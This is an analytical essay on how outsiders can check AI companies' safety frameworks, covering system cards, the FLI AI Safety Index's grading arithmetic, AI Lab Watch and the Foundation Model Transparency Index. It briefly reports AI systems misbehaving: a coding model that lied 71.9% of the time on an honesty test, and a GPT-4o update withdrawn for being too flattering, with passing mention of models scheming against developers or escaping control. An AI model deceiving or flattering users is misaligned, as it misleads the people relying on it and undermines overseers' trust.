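Anyone can check on launch day whether a system card exists, without having to interpret a table. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one and published one in August. At Seoul, xAI had agreed to be open about how it puts its safety framework into practice, but at launch it had told the public nothing about how it had done so for Grok 4, its most capable model. The missing card shows a lapse in disclosure, not necessarily in conduct. There was also little policy to compare a card with. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's findings on several companies, reports that xAI's framework at the time was a draft made up largely of placeholders and that the fuller version came in August, six months late.

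That fuller version contained an unusually clear rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that coding models act on their own, which arguably increases the risk that they escape control.

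In Google's case, the question was whether a release was new enough to need a new card. Google's framework promises to evaluate a model again when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

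A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher, a member of the group that made the complaint, infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update, which would make the card seven days late. Google's account contradicts this. But the jump in the score is hard to describe as anything other than a material increase in performance, so the promise to evaluate applied whichever model Deep Think was using. Google says it kept that promise, but outsiders can't confirm this without published results.

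### Which rules an outsider can check

The easiest rules to check are promises to publish something. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, results for each of its three areas of risk, and its reasons for deploying the model. The GPT-5.3-Codex card includes all of these, which a reader can confirm in an afternoon. The next easiest are rules with a number and a named test, because outsiders may be able to run the test themselves. These rules must also state which models they cover, as Grok Code Fast 1 shows.

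When a rule applies only if a company gives its own model a certain rating, outsiders can check compliance only if the company gives that rating. If OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex below High, critics could not have said that a required safeguard was missing. Companies have a reason to choose the lower rating. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, said that its earlier version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. OpenAI also volunteered that its monitoring was inadequate. A company with a vaguer framework and a less detailed system card would have passed. Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI broke the law, worries that SB 53 punishes it for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them.

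Outsiders usually can't check rules about what happens inside a company, such as how well it guards its weights or whether it has really halted development. They learn about these matters when the company tells them or when something goes wrong in public, as it did at Hugging Face. Outsiders can partly check one of OpenAI's rules. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it says so publicly. An outsider can look for the announcement but can't tell whether OpenAI relaxed its safeguards without making one.

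Some rules leave nothing to check because the company can't break them. OpenAI promises independent testing of a model's dangerous abilities only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible", so it could release a model with no outside testing and still comply.

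## Grading the whole company with a composite index

A composite index combines evidence on policies, conduct and outcomes into one grade per company, to assess whether a company is more careful than its rivals. Checking one release against one rule can show only that a company broke that rule. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since November 2024. The latest came out in July 2026 and was still the newest listed on the institute's home page in early December. It covers evidence only through June 3, so OpenAI's grade doesn't reflect the attack on Hugging Face or California's lawsuit.

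### From 37 indicators to one letter

The Index divides its 37 indicators among six domains. For each domain, the Institute's staff compile a grading sheet of evidence about every company, drawn from model cards, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and the companies' answers to a survey. They send the sheets to seven outside experts, who do all the grading. The experts include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who coauthored the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

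Not every reviewer grades every domain. For each domain they grade, reviewers give each company a single letter and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. The Institute then converts the letters to numbers on the US grade scale, where an A is worth 4, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3. It averages the reviewers' numbers to get a domain score, averages the six domain scores to get an overall score, and converts that back into a letter.

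Suppose three reviewers grade the fictional Larch AI on Risk Assessment and give it a B, a C+ and a D. Those grades convert to 3.0, 2.3 and 1.0, which average 2.1, so Larch gets a C. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers see only the C and can't tell that one reviewer gave Larch a D.

There is a good argument for letting reviewers choose their own weights. There is no agreed figure for how much a bug bounty matters compared with a test by outside experts, and an expert can notice that one bad fact cancels several good ones. But two reviewers can agree on every fact in the same sheet and still give different grades. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this tension, and also that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel sided against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. Outsiders can't know whether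 that affected any grade.

Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has, and the reviewers cannot change that. Three of the four indicators in Governance & Accountability are about whistleblowing, while Information Sharing has ten indicators on subjects from system prompts to lobbying. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, whistleblowing would make up 12.5% of a company's total, outside testing before release 2.8%, and the reporting of serious incidents 1.7%. Probably no one would choose these proportions deliberately.

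### The results

| Company | Overall | Safety Frameworks | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | C+ | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C+ | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C- | D+ | D- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | D- | F | C- | F | F | D |
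| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | F | C- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | D- | F | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D- | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The overall letter grades appear to be rounded down. OpenAI scored 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The Future of Life Institute gives it a C on its website but a C+ in one passage of the full report. Rounding to the nearest grade would give OpenAI a C+ and Anthropic, which is 0.04 short, a B-.

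The rounding method matters more at the bottom of the table. One of the Institute's key findings is that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. Rounding to the nearest grade would give xAI and DeepSeek a D-, and only Mistral would fail.

### Promises, practice and harm

The Safety Frameworks domain grades what companies promise. Risk Assessment is meant to grade what they do, and Current Harms is meant to grade what results. Meta gets a C- for its promises, a D+ for its testing and a D- for harms, while xAI gets a D, a D- and an F. Z.ai and Alibaba have no safety framework, but each gets a C- on harms. These grades may seem to show that Meta and xAI promise more than they deliver.

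The grades are a poor test of companies' safety frameworks because the index's domains cover different risks. Safety frameworks mostly concern large-scale disasters. The Current Harms domain covers four sets of safety benchmarks, along with watermarking, privacy, military use, how easily users can strip out a model's safeguards, and the company's record of incidents. In assessing Meta, one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Criticism of xAI concerned reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. These are serious harms, but neither company's framework was written to prevent them, so they are poor evidence of whether the company kept to its framework or whether the framework works.

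Risk Assessment covers the right risks, and of the six domains it comes closest to a conduct score for safety frameworks. The leaders got only a C+. No company had run a human uplift trial on the model the Index looked at. Such a trial gives some people the model and others only ordinary tools, then measures how much more harm the first group could do. Almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed the timing of its outside testing relative to use by its own staff, and it said the testing finished after a period of broad internal use. The Institute now recommends that OpenAI test before broad internal use. It makes no comparable criticism of the companies that didn't disclose their timing, though some of them may do the same thing.

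The Safety Frameworks score reflects conduct as well as text. The reviewers raised Z.ai's and Alibaba's scores slightly because the companies have dedicated safety teams. The Institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. It summarizes that regulation in the grading sheets because a Chinese company may follow a draft government standard as closely as an American company follows a voluntary promise. This seems fair to the companies, but part of a company's grade may then reflect the country it is in.

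Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ in December 2025 to a B- in July 2026, even though the company had weakened its main commitment. It had promised to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous, but now promised only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel still judged the document the most detailed of all, with clear definitions, tiers of risk, and outside checks on whether the company follows its procedures. The added detail apparently made up for the loss of the framework's most important promise.

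The other three domains mix promises with practice. Existential Safety covers published strategies for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, as well as research and the monitoring of models inside the company. Information Sharing mostly covers disclosure, though some of its indicators record only whether a company signed a pledge or answered the Institute's survey. In Governance, the text of Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that barred a former insider from criticizing it. This example is the best argument for giving reviewers discretion, since a fixed formula might have given Meta credit for the policy without counting the conduct that contradicted it.

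### Working out Anthropic's grade

Anthropic's six letter grades are enough to test the index's arithmetic. The first column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 | July letter as a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | B | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current Harms | C+ | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety Frameworks | C+ | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential Safety | D | D+ | 1.3 |
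| Governance & Accountability | B- | B | 3.0 |
| Information Sharing | A- | B+ | 3.3 |
| Average of the letters | 2.50 | 2.55 | |
| Published score | 2.67 | 2.66 | |

The six July numbers add up to 15.3, for an average of 2.55. The Institute got 2.66 because it averaged the unrounded domain scores. If it also rounds those scores down to letter grades, a B- can stand for anything from 2.7 to just under 3.0, and the six letters fit any average from 2.55 to just under 2.90.

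The gap of 0.11 is small, but larger than some of the differences people would want to read off the Index. Anthropic appears to have improved slightly between the two editions based on its letter grades, but to have got very slightly worse based on its published scores. Alibaba's letter grades are better than Z.ai's on average, yet Z.ai's published score is 0.01 higher.

Anthropic's overall grade did not change in seven months, but all six of its component grades did. Four rose by one step, Information Sharing fell by one, and Risk Assessment fell by two, from B to C+. Neither of Anthropic's totals shows these changes.

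The choice of domains affects the grades more than the rounding does. Existential Safety is Anthropic's weakest domain, and the Institute notes that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. Without it, Anthropic's other five letter grades average 2.80, which is a B-. A better estimate multiplies the published score of 2.66 by six and subtracts the 1.3 to 1.7 points that a D+ can represent. That leaves an average between 2.85 and 2.93 over five domains, which is also a B-. OpenAI would rise to a C+, and Google DeepMind would stay at a C.

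A reader who thinks loss of control over AI is the main danger might instead want Existential Safety to count for half the total. Anthropic would then score between 2.1 and 2.3 and get a C. So the same evidence, graded by the same reviewers, can produce a B-, a C+ or a C, depending on how much weight a reader gives one kind of risk.

An index could also grade each company by its worst domain. Averaging lets a company make up for a bad domain with a good one, which is reasonable if each domain is valuable on its own but not if safety depends on all of them at once. Publishing system prompts, for example, does nothing to control a model that has escaped. Graded by their worst domains, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F.

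The ranking is more robust than the letter grades, at least at the top. Anthropic has or shares the highest letter grade in all six domains, so it stays first under almost any weights. OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, but by less than a full grade step. Lower down, the order depends on the weights. Without the Current Harms domain, xAI would be roughly level with Z.ai and Alibaba instead of behind them.

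Comparisons between domains are also somewhat uncertain, because different reviewers grade different domains and a strict group could lower all nine companies' grades in one domain. The panel gave substantive reasons for the low marks in Existential Safety, chiefly that even the three leaders have no explicit strategy. But outsiders cannot check how much of the gap between Anthropic's D+ in that domain and its B+ in Information Sharing comes from who was grading.

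Finally, a first place in the index is easy to misread. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, takes Anthropic's top rank to mean that it is the safest AI company in the world, and contrasts this with reports linking its technology to a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know how the military had used its system. The reviewers criticized the company for "questionable military engagements", but military use is one of nine indicators in one of six domains. If the indicators in that domain had equal weight, changing the military-use grade from an F to an A would raise the total by 0.07. Reviewers can give the indicator more weight, but the Institute reports that they explicitly discussed military use only for Anthropic, even though OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped earlier bans on military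 work.

### Scores, ranks and letters over time

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Both moves are correct, but ranks are a bad guide to how much a company changed. In December, the companies in fourth to eighth place were all within 0.2 points of one another, so a small change in score could move a company past several others.

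Alibaba rose from eighth to sixth although its score fell from 0.98 to 0.87. DeepSeek lost 0.55 points, slightly more than xAI, but dropped only one place because it was already near the bottom. Letter grades can also give a misleading picture of score changes. OpenAI went from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points, while Google DeepMind lost 0.07 and kept its C.

Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved its score, by 0.22. Companies may have got worse, and Russell, in a comment on the Future of Life Institute's website, says that they have backed away from earlier commitments to match their safety measures to their models' abilities. But the Institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and Robert Trager had joined the review panel. The existing reviewers may have become stricter too. The Index keeps most of its indicators stable so that readers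 can follow companies over time, which works for a fall as large as xAI's, but a change of 0.03 is hard to interpret.

### One author and visible weights

The Index spreads its judgments over seven people and keeps most of them private. AI Lab Watch (2025) did the opposite. Zach Stein-Perlman launched this scorecard in April 2024 and ran it alone, without funding. It listed actions that companies could take to prevent extreme risks, scored each company on them as a percentage, and showed how much every category counted. In May 2025 it reappeared with a new design and entirely new content. By mid-July it covered seven companies, and the top three scored as follows:

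| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Preventing models from scheming against their developers | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Contributing to safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
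| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% |

To get a company's total, you multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. Anthropic, for example, gets 11.9 points for testing (27% of 44), 0.6 for scheming and 9.5 for research. Its points across all seven categories add up to 27.47, which the site shows as 27%. Readers who disagree with the weights can replace them. If all seven categories counted equally, the three companies would score about 26%, 20% and 15% and rank in the same order, so Stein-Perlman's weights hardly affect the top of the table.

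Meta scored 5%, and about 85% of that came from its contributions to safety research. Without that category, its total would be below 1%. Publishing research is useful, but it has little to do with whether a company tests its own models properly or keeps its promises about them.

The percentages look harsh next to the Index's grades, partly because the standard is demanding. Under the standard, for example, companies should be preparing to protect their models even from priority operations by the world's most capable intelligence agencies, and the best score on that was 5%.

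Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, admitted to not feeling great about the scorecard's numbers and described the site as mainly a collection of information. Anders Lindström liked the breakdown of each company's position but called it silly to give "a score based on guesswork". He also asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, which nobody in the discussion answered. Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why there were so many numbers if Stein-Perlman didn't trust them. Stein-Perlman replied that they were "much better than nothing", conveyed a lot of real information, and had no better substitute. Oliver Habryka, who worked on the design, added that they helped readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

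Lindström has a point about the scale. A score of 100% would presumably mean full marks on every action listed, but 37% doesn't correspond to any particular level of safety, and the difference between 1% and 3% doesn't matter. But "guesswork" goes too far, because the scores summarize public evidence that readers could look up by clicking on a cell, and a gap as big as the one between Anthropic's 44% and Meta's 1% for testing can't be an accident of judgment. The Index is open to much the same objection, since its grades are also judgments about public evidence. Averaging several experts' grades should cancel out some of their quirks, but it makes it harder for readers to see where a grade came from.

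A scorecard that depends on one person can also go out of date when that person stops updating it. AI Lab Watch was last updated on September 15, 2025, and Stein-Perlman's profile now lists it as a previous project. Its percentages describe the companies as they were in mid-2025, before Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause and before SB 53 took effect. The Index still uses the site's list of companies' safety research as evidence on Existential Safety, but the Future of Life Institute has to add newer research itself, along with research by companies that AI Lab Watch never covered.

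## Relying on what companies report about themselves

Almost all the evidence behind these grades comes from the companies being graded. They run most of the safety tests, often on models that nobody outside the company has seen yet, and report the results. Raters also tend to prefer company documents. The White House study accepted only these, and the Future of Life Institute puts them first where it can.

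Outside testers only partly solve the problem, because their findings often reach the public through the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers need its approval to publish results from pre-release testing, and that it has the final say on what goes into its system cards. Google DeepMind also has the final say on its model cards. According to OpenAI, though, METR noted after one such review that the redactions had not changed its conclusions. The Institute admits that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

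### Good practice, bad practice and silence

Raters who depend on such evidence can miss good practice that a company never disclosed, credit bad practice that it described well, or misread a silence that fits either. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT have published three times since 2023, has examples of all three. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT.)

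*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) reported that the German developer Aleph Alpha employs all its data workers itself, in Germany, where German labor law protects them. The company had not made this public before the researchers asked, so a rater relying on public information could not have given it credit for the practice.

Poor testing is harder to detect when a company describes it well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that four of 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results at launch. Of those four, only IBM also published the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat the tests. Readers of the other three companies' results might struggle to tell a careful test from a careless one.

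Companies leave information undisclosed for many reasons. Companies told Bommasani and colleagues that they feared lawsuits over their training data or wanted to protect trade secrets. Some didn't have the information, and large companies had trouble getting lawyers, engineers and executives to agree on a disclosure.

### A score for disclosure

The Transparency Index scores companies on disclosure, not safety. It consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about each company and its flagship model, on subjects from training data to water use. A company gets a point for each sufficiently specific answer, even if the answer isn't reassuring. OpenAI's score rose by one point in 2024, and its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

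The total is also a poor guide to how open a company is about safety. Only ten of the 100 questions in the 2025 edition cover risks and model mitigations. OpenAI's total was only 35, but it scored seven out of ten on these questions, the same as Anthropic. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72 in total but four out of ten on risks and mitigations. IBM's 95 is the highest total in the Index's history, yet IBM is one of the Seoul signatories that METR lists without a full safety framework.

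### Why the average rose and fell

| Edition | Companies | Who compiled the evidence | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public documents | Original 100 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | Same 100 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | Nine unchanged, 36 revised, 55 new | 41 |

These averages might suggest that companies became much more open and then changed their minds. Most of the movement has other explanations.

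In 2024 the questions and scoring standards stayed the same, but the researchers asked companies to submit evidence instead of searching for it themselves. They wanted to avoid overlooking documents, get clearer answers and save themselves work. The average score rose by 21 points. Bommasani and colleagues attribute 14 of those points to information that companies made public during the process, so disclosure did increase, though because the researchers asked for it. The other seven points could reflect earlier disclosures, newer models, or published information that the 2023 search had missed. About two of the seven come from the change in which companies were scored, since the eight that appeared in both editions gained 19 points on average.

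Even where disclosure really improved, practice may not have changed. The researchers scored AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, twice on the same model, and its score rose from 25 in 2023 to 75 seven months later. The company could not change how it had trained a finished model, but it could publish far more about it, including the model's first model card. OpenAI, also scored on the same model both times, went from 48 to 49, so AI21 Labs overtook it.

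The fall of 17 points in 2025 can be split up using the companies' individual scores:

| Companies included | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 in 2024 | 57.9 |
| The nine that stayed, in 2024 | 55.3 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49.2 |
| All 13 in 2025 | 40.7 |

Changes in which companies the Index covered account for about 11 of the 17 points. Five companies with an average score of 63 left, and four with an average of 21.5 joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI). The nine that stayed account for the other six points, four of them from Mistral, which fell from 55 to 18. Mistral had switched its flagship from an open model, which anyone can download, to a closed one. It also submitted no report this time, so its fall reflects changes in both behavior and method.

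The score for the seven companies that submitted reports in both years fell by only two points, from 56 to 54. Even that drop may not reflect a change in their behavior, because Wan and colleagues had replaced or revised 91 of the 100 questions. Some questions became stricter, such as one that now required a company to list the abilities it had specifically trained its model for, instead of vaguely describing what the model can do. Others became easier, for example by asking for the five largest sources of data instead of all of them.

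Some companies' scores also changed much more than the average did. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14. Because of the new questions, it is impossible to tell how much of each change came from the company's behavior, but some of it clearly did. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the energy it used. Both companies became less open on those points, but that is not evidence that they trained their models less carefully.

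The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The average score doesn't properly reflect this, because Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined and received no score, while xAI, which didn't submit a report either, received 14 because the researchers thought it too important to leave out. One company that declined argued that this kind of transparency doesn't suit companies that sell to other businesses, but the three highest scorers all do so.

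### Who writes the report

In the 2025 edition, the seven companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54. The six whose reports the researchers prepared averaged 25.

Wan and colleagues mainly attribute this to companies disclosing things that outsiders couldn't have found, such as how they organize their staff. They add that companies that decline to write a report may be less open anyway. To test this, they compared the two groups on six questions about inherently public information, such as whether anyone can download the model. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5.

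That gap looks modest because every company in the Index got two of the six points, for publishing terms of use and a log of changes. On the four questions where companies differed, the averages were 2.6 and 1.5, a ratio much closer to the twofold gap in the totals. Four questions are too few to be sure, but general openness may explain more of the gap in the totals than the original comparison suggests.

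All 13 companies could also reply to the researchers about their initial scores, and corrections and new disclosures at this stage raised scores by almost ten points on average.

### Searching with an AI agent

For the six companies without reports of their own, Wan and colleagues also tried an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. For each question, the agent could search the company's websites up to ten times and read any PDFs it found. The researchers searched separately and then compared the results.

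For the average company, the agent missed information the researchers had found on eight questions, but found information they had missed on 13. It did best on how companies distribute and monitor their models, where the evidence is scattered over many pages. It did worst on training data and computing power, which required close reading of a few long documents. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check everything it found, and people decided all the scores.

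Experts who spent weeks on the task still overlooked published information on 13 questions, about one in eight. Not all of it would have earned a point, but some zeros in ratings that rely on searching must mean only that the raters didn't find the right page. Newer models will probably find more such pages, though they can't find information a company never published.

### Asking the companies directly

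The Future of Life Institute sent out the survey for its latest index in April 2026. The Institute counts 35 questions, though the published form has 34. They cover whistleblowing, outside testing, how companies' own staff use new models, and general safety practices. Most are multiple choice, and companies can skip any of them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition. The Institute publishes the answers in full and asks companies not to include anything confidential, so the survey can't reveal information that companies keep secret.

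This edition included more detailed questions about the independence of outside testers, including their financial ties to the company. OpenAI listed METR and the US and UK government institutes that test AI as having no such ties. It listed Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio as having no role in its governance, but left them off the list of those without financial ties. METR had declined to test OpenAI's latest model directly because it lacked the capacity. Of these six, only the two government institutes both tested the model and were listed as having no financial ties. OpenAI also gives testers free credits to use its models, which it doesn't regard as a financial incentive.

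Google DeepMind reported that it pays outside testers for their time and that the payments don't depend on their conclusions. Anthropic and Meta also reported outside testing but left the question about payment blank. Payment doesn't make a tester dishonest, but a rater who counts outside tests as independent evidence needs to know whether the testers were paid, and would find this information in few system cards.

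Some answers are much easier to confirm than others. When asked how far it had put its safety framework into practice, Google DeepMind chose the highest option, "fully implemented", and linked to the framework and a model card. Outsiders can confirm that both documents exist and that the card describes tests, but not that every internal process and security measure works as described. Google also qualified its answer by referring to safeguards required by "the risks we have detected", so a safeguard it hasn't needed yet wouldn't count as missing. OpenAI chose "implementation in progress", which may mean that it is further behind or that it read the question more strictly.

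Outsiders can check part of OpenAI's answer on emergencies. OpenAI wrote that it can quickly withdraw a model worldwide, and that it did so in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. That withdrawal was public, so outsiders know that OpenAI can do this. The question also asked whether it can do so within 12 hours and whether it has tested this for models its staff use, and outsiders don't know either. Z.ai ticked all five emergency measures on the form, including quick withdrawal, without giving an example. A rater who counted ticks would score Z.ai above OpenAI, even though Z.ai's evidence is weaker.

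The published answers also contain at least one apparent mistake. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had released the same version of a model that they tested. The answer in OpenAI's column is about "3.1 Pro", a Google model, and Google's column has the same text, so readers can't tell what OpenAI answered. Google chose the option for companies that had described all later changes in the model's documentation, but it commented that the model card summary didn't mention the changes, which it considered very minor.

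### What to do with silence

Suppose a rater looks for ten safety practices at the fictional Larch AI. Public documents show that Larch follows four and fails to follow one, and they don't mention the other five. Larch scores 40% if the rater counts those five as not followed, and 80% if the rater leaves them out. The true figure could be anything from 40% to 90%.

If raters left out the unknowns, Larch would have an incentive to delete the page that admits its one failure, because doing so would raise its score from 80% to 100%. If silence counts as zero, deleting the page gains Larch nothing, and publishing evidence of another good practice adds ten points. Larch can therefore correct an unfair zero itself, as AI21 Labs did when it submitted its report. In an index of disclosure, a zero for silence isn't a penalty, because the index measures what companies disclose. When raters use the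 same rule to score conduct, the zero is a guess about what the company does.

The main objection to the rule, which also came up with the White House scores, is that companies may have good reason to keep their security secret. Wan and colleagues think this argument goes too far. To answer their question on preventing theft, a company only has to describe its measures, which they believe it can do with little or no loss of security. Eight of the 13 companies did so, including Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for not answering other questions.

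They are probably right about general descriptions, but a general description doesn't help much in judging whether the security is good. So it seems fair to mark a company down for publishing nothing about its security, but not to treat a lack of detail as a sign that the security is weak.

Security is only part of why companies withhold information. For 27 of the 100 questions, Anthropic said that the information was proprietary and that it wanted to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google gave both kinds of reason, writing that figures on computing power could help competitors and that attackers might combine them with other facts to reverse engineer its models. An outsider can't tell which concern led Google to withhold the figures.

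Raters can at least record different reasons for not disclosing information separately. Since 2025, the Transparency Index has given a point to companies that say they lack a piece of information and name the supplier that has it. But the index counts only public disclosures, so a company that showed a regulator everything about its security and told the public nothing would get a zero on security. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act also provides for disclosure to governments and business customers.

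## Whether graders and scorecards agree

Two people can read the same company documents and score them differently. If they often do, a company's grade depends partly on who graded it. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which independent graders give the same evidence the same scores. The White House study and the Foundation Model Transparency Index both report how often their graders agreed. The AI Safety Index doesn't, and Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, don't report it for their scores of twelve safety frameworks either.

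### How often two graders agree

In the White House study, Wang and colleagues had two graders who matched on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6%. That sounds high, but every question had only two possible answers, so two graders who never opened a document would also match on many of them. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

*Measuring agreement among several raters* explains kappa as the agreement the graders reached beyond chance (Pₒ − Pₑ), divided by the most they could have reached beyond chance (1 − Pₑ). Pₒ is the share of scores on which the graders matched, and Pₑ is the share on which they would match by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

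Chance agreement depends on how often each grader gave a point. Wang and colleagues released only the final scores, after discussion, so nobody outside the project can calculate the real kappa. But the final scores average about 53%, so each grader probably gave a point about that often. By chance, both would then give a point 28% of the time (0.53 × 0.53) and both would withhold it 22% of the time (0.47 × 0.47), so they would agree 50% of the time. That makes kappa (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.51, which is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

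The assumption makes little difference. With 75.6% agreement on yes-or-no questions, kappa can't exceed 0.54, however the two graders split their points. If the discussions changed only the disputed scores, kappa was at least about 0.46.

Researchers often describe kappa using bands proposed by the statisticians Landis and Koch, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Wang and colleagues call their 75.6% "substantial agreement", which is reasonable in ordinary English, but their kappa is moderate on the Landis and Koch scale. The bands are arbitrary, as *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* acknowledges while using them to judge how consistently observers classify shoulder fractures.

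The 117 disagreements come to about seven per company, or 24 percentage points of a company's total. Many of the companies in the middle of the table are separated by less than that, and another team might have settled some of the disagreements differently.

The Transparency Index graders agreed more often:

| Rating | Scores | Disagreements | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House study | 480 | 117 | 75.6% | About 0.51 (estimate) |
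| Transparency Index 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 0.67 (published) |
| Transparency Index 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | About 0.70 (estimate) |
| Transparency Index 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | About 0.75 to 0.78 (estimate) |

The 2023 figures come from Stanford CRFM, the 2024 figures from Bommasani and colleagues, and the 2025 figures from Wan and colleagues. As before, the estimates use the average score to approximate how often each grader gave a point. The 2025 range allows for the initial scores having been about ten points lower than the final ones. The only published kappa, 0.67 for 2023, provides a check on this method, which gives 0.68.

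The two projects can be compared fairly directly, because Wang and colleagues modeled their method on the 2023 Index and two of them had worked on it. The projects differed most in their questions. The Index researchers wrote their own, and by 2025 each question came with notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good enough answer. Wang and colleagues took theirs word for word from the White House, and they name that ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement. So a vague promise is not only harder to enforce but also makes a company's score less reliable.

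In 2023, the two researchers also sometimes disagreed because one had missed a document that the other had found. Companies then had two weeks to contest their scores. Eight of the ten did, disputing 8.75 scores each on average, and their totals rose by an average of 1.25 points. This suggests that the researchers rarely withheld a point they should have given. It doesn't show whether they gave points too generously, since no company has a reason to dispute those.

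The meaning of a kappa value depends on how often graders say yes, which matters when comparing ratings. *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells* makes this point about classifying cells in tumors. Suppose two graders each pass 95% of companies on an easy indicator. They would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so if they actually agree 90% of the time, kappa is slightly below zero, even though neither was careless. Average scores in the four ratings above run from 37% to 58%, close enough to an even split that the yes rate hardly affects the comparison.

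### Ratings with no agreement figure

At SaferAI, one researcher initially scored three of the four parts of the rating (identifying, analyzing and treating risks), and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more researchers then reviewed all 780 scores, and the team revised them until disagreements were "minimal", as Stelling and colleagues put it.

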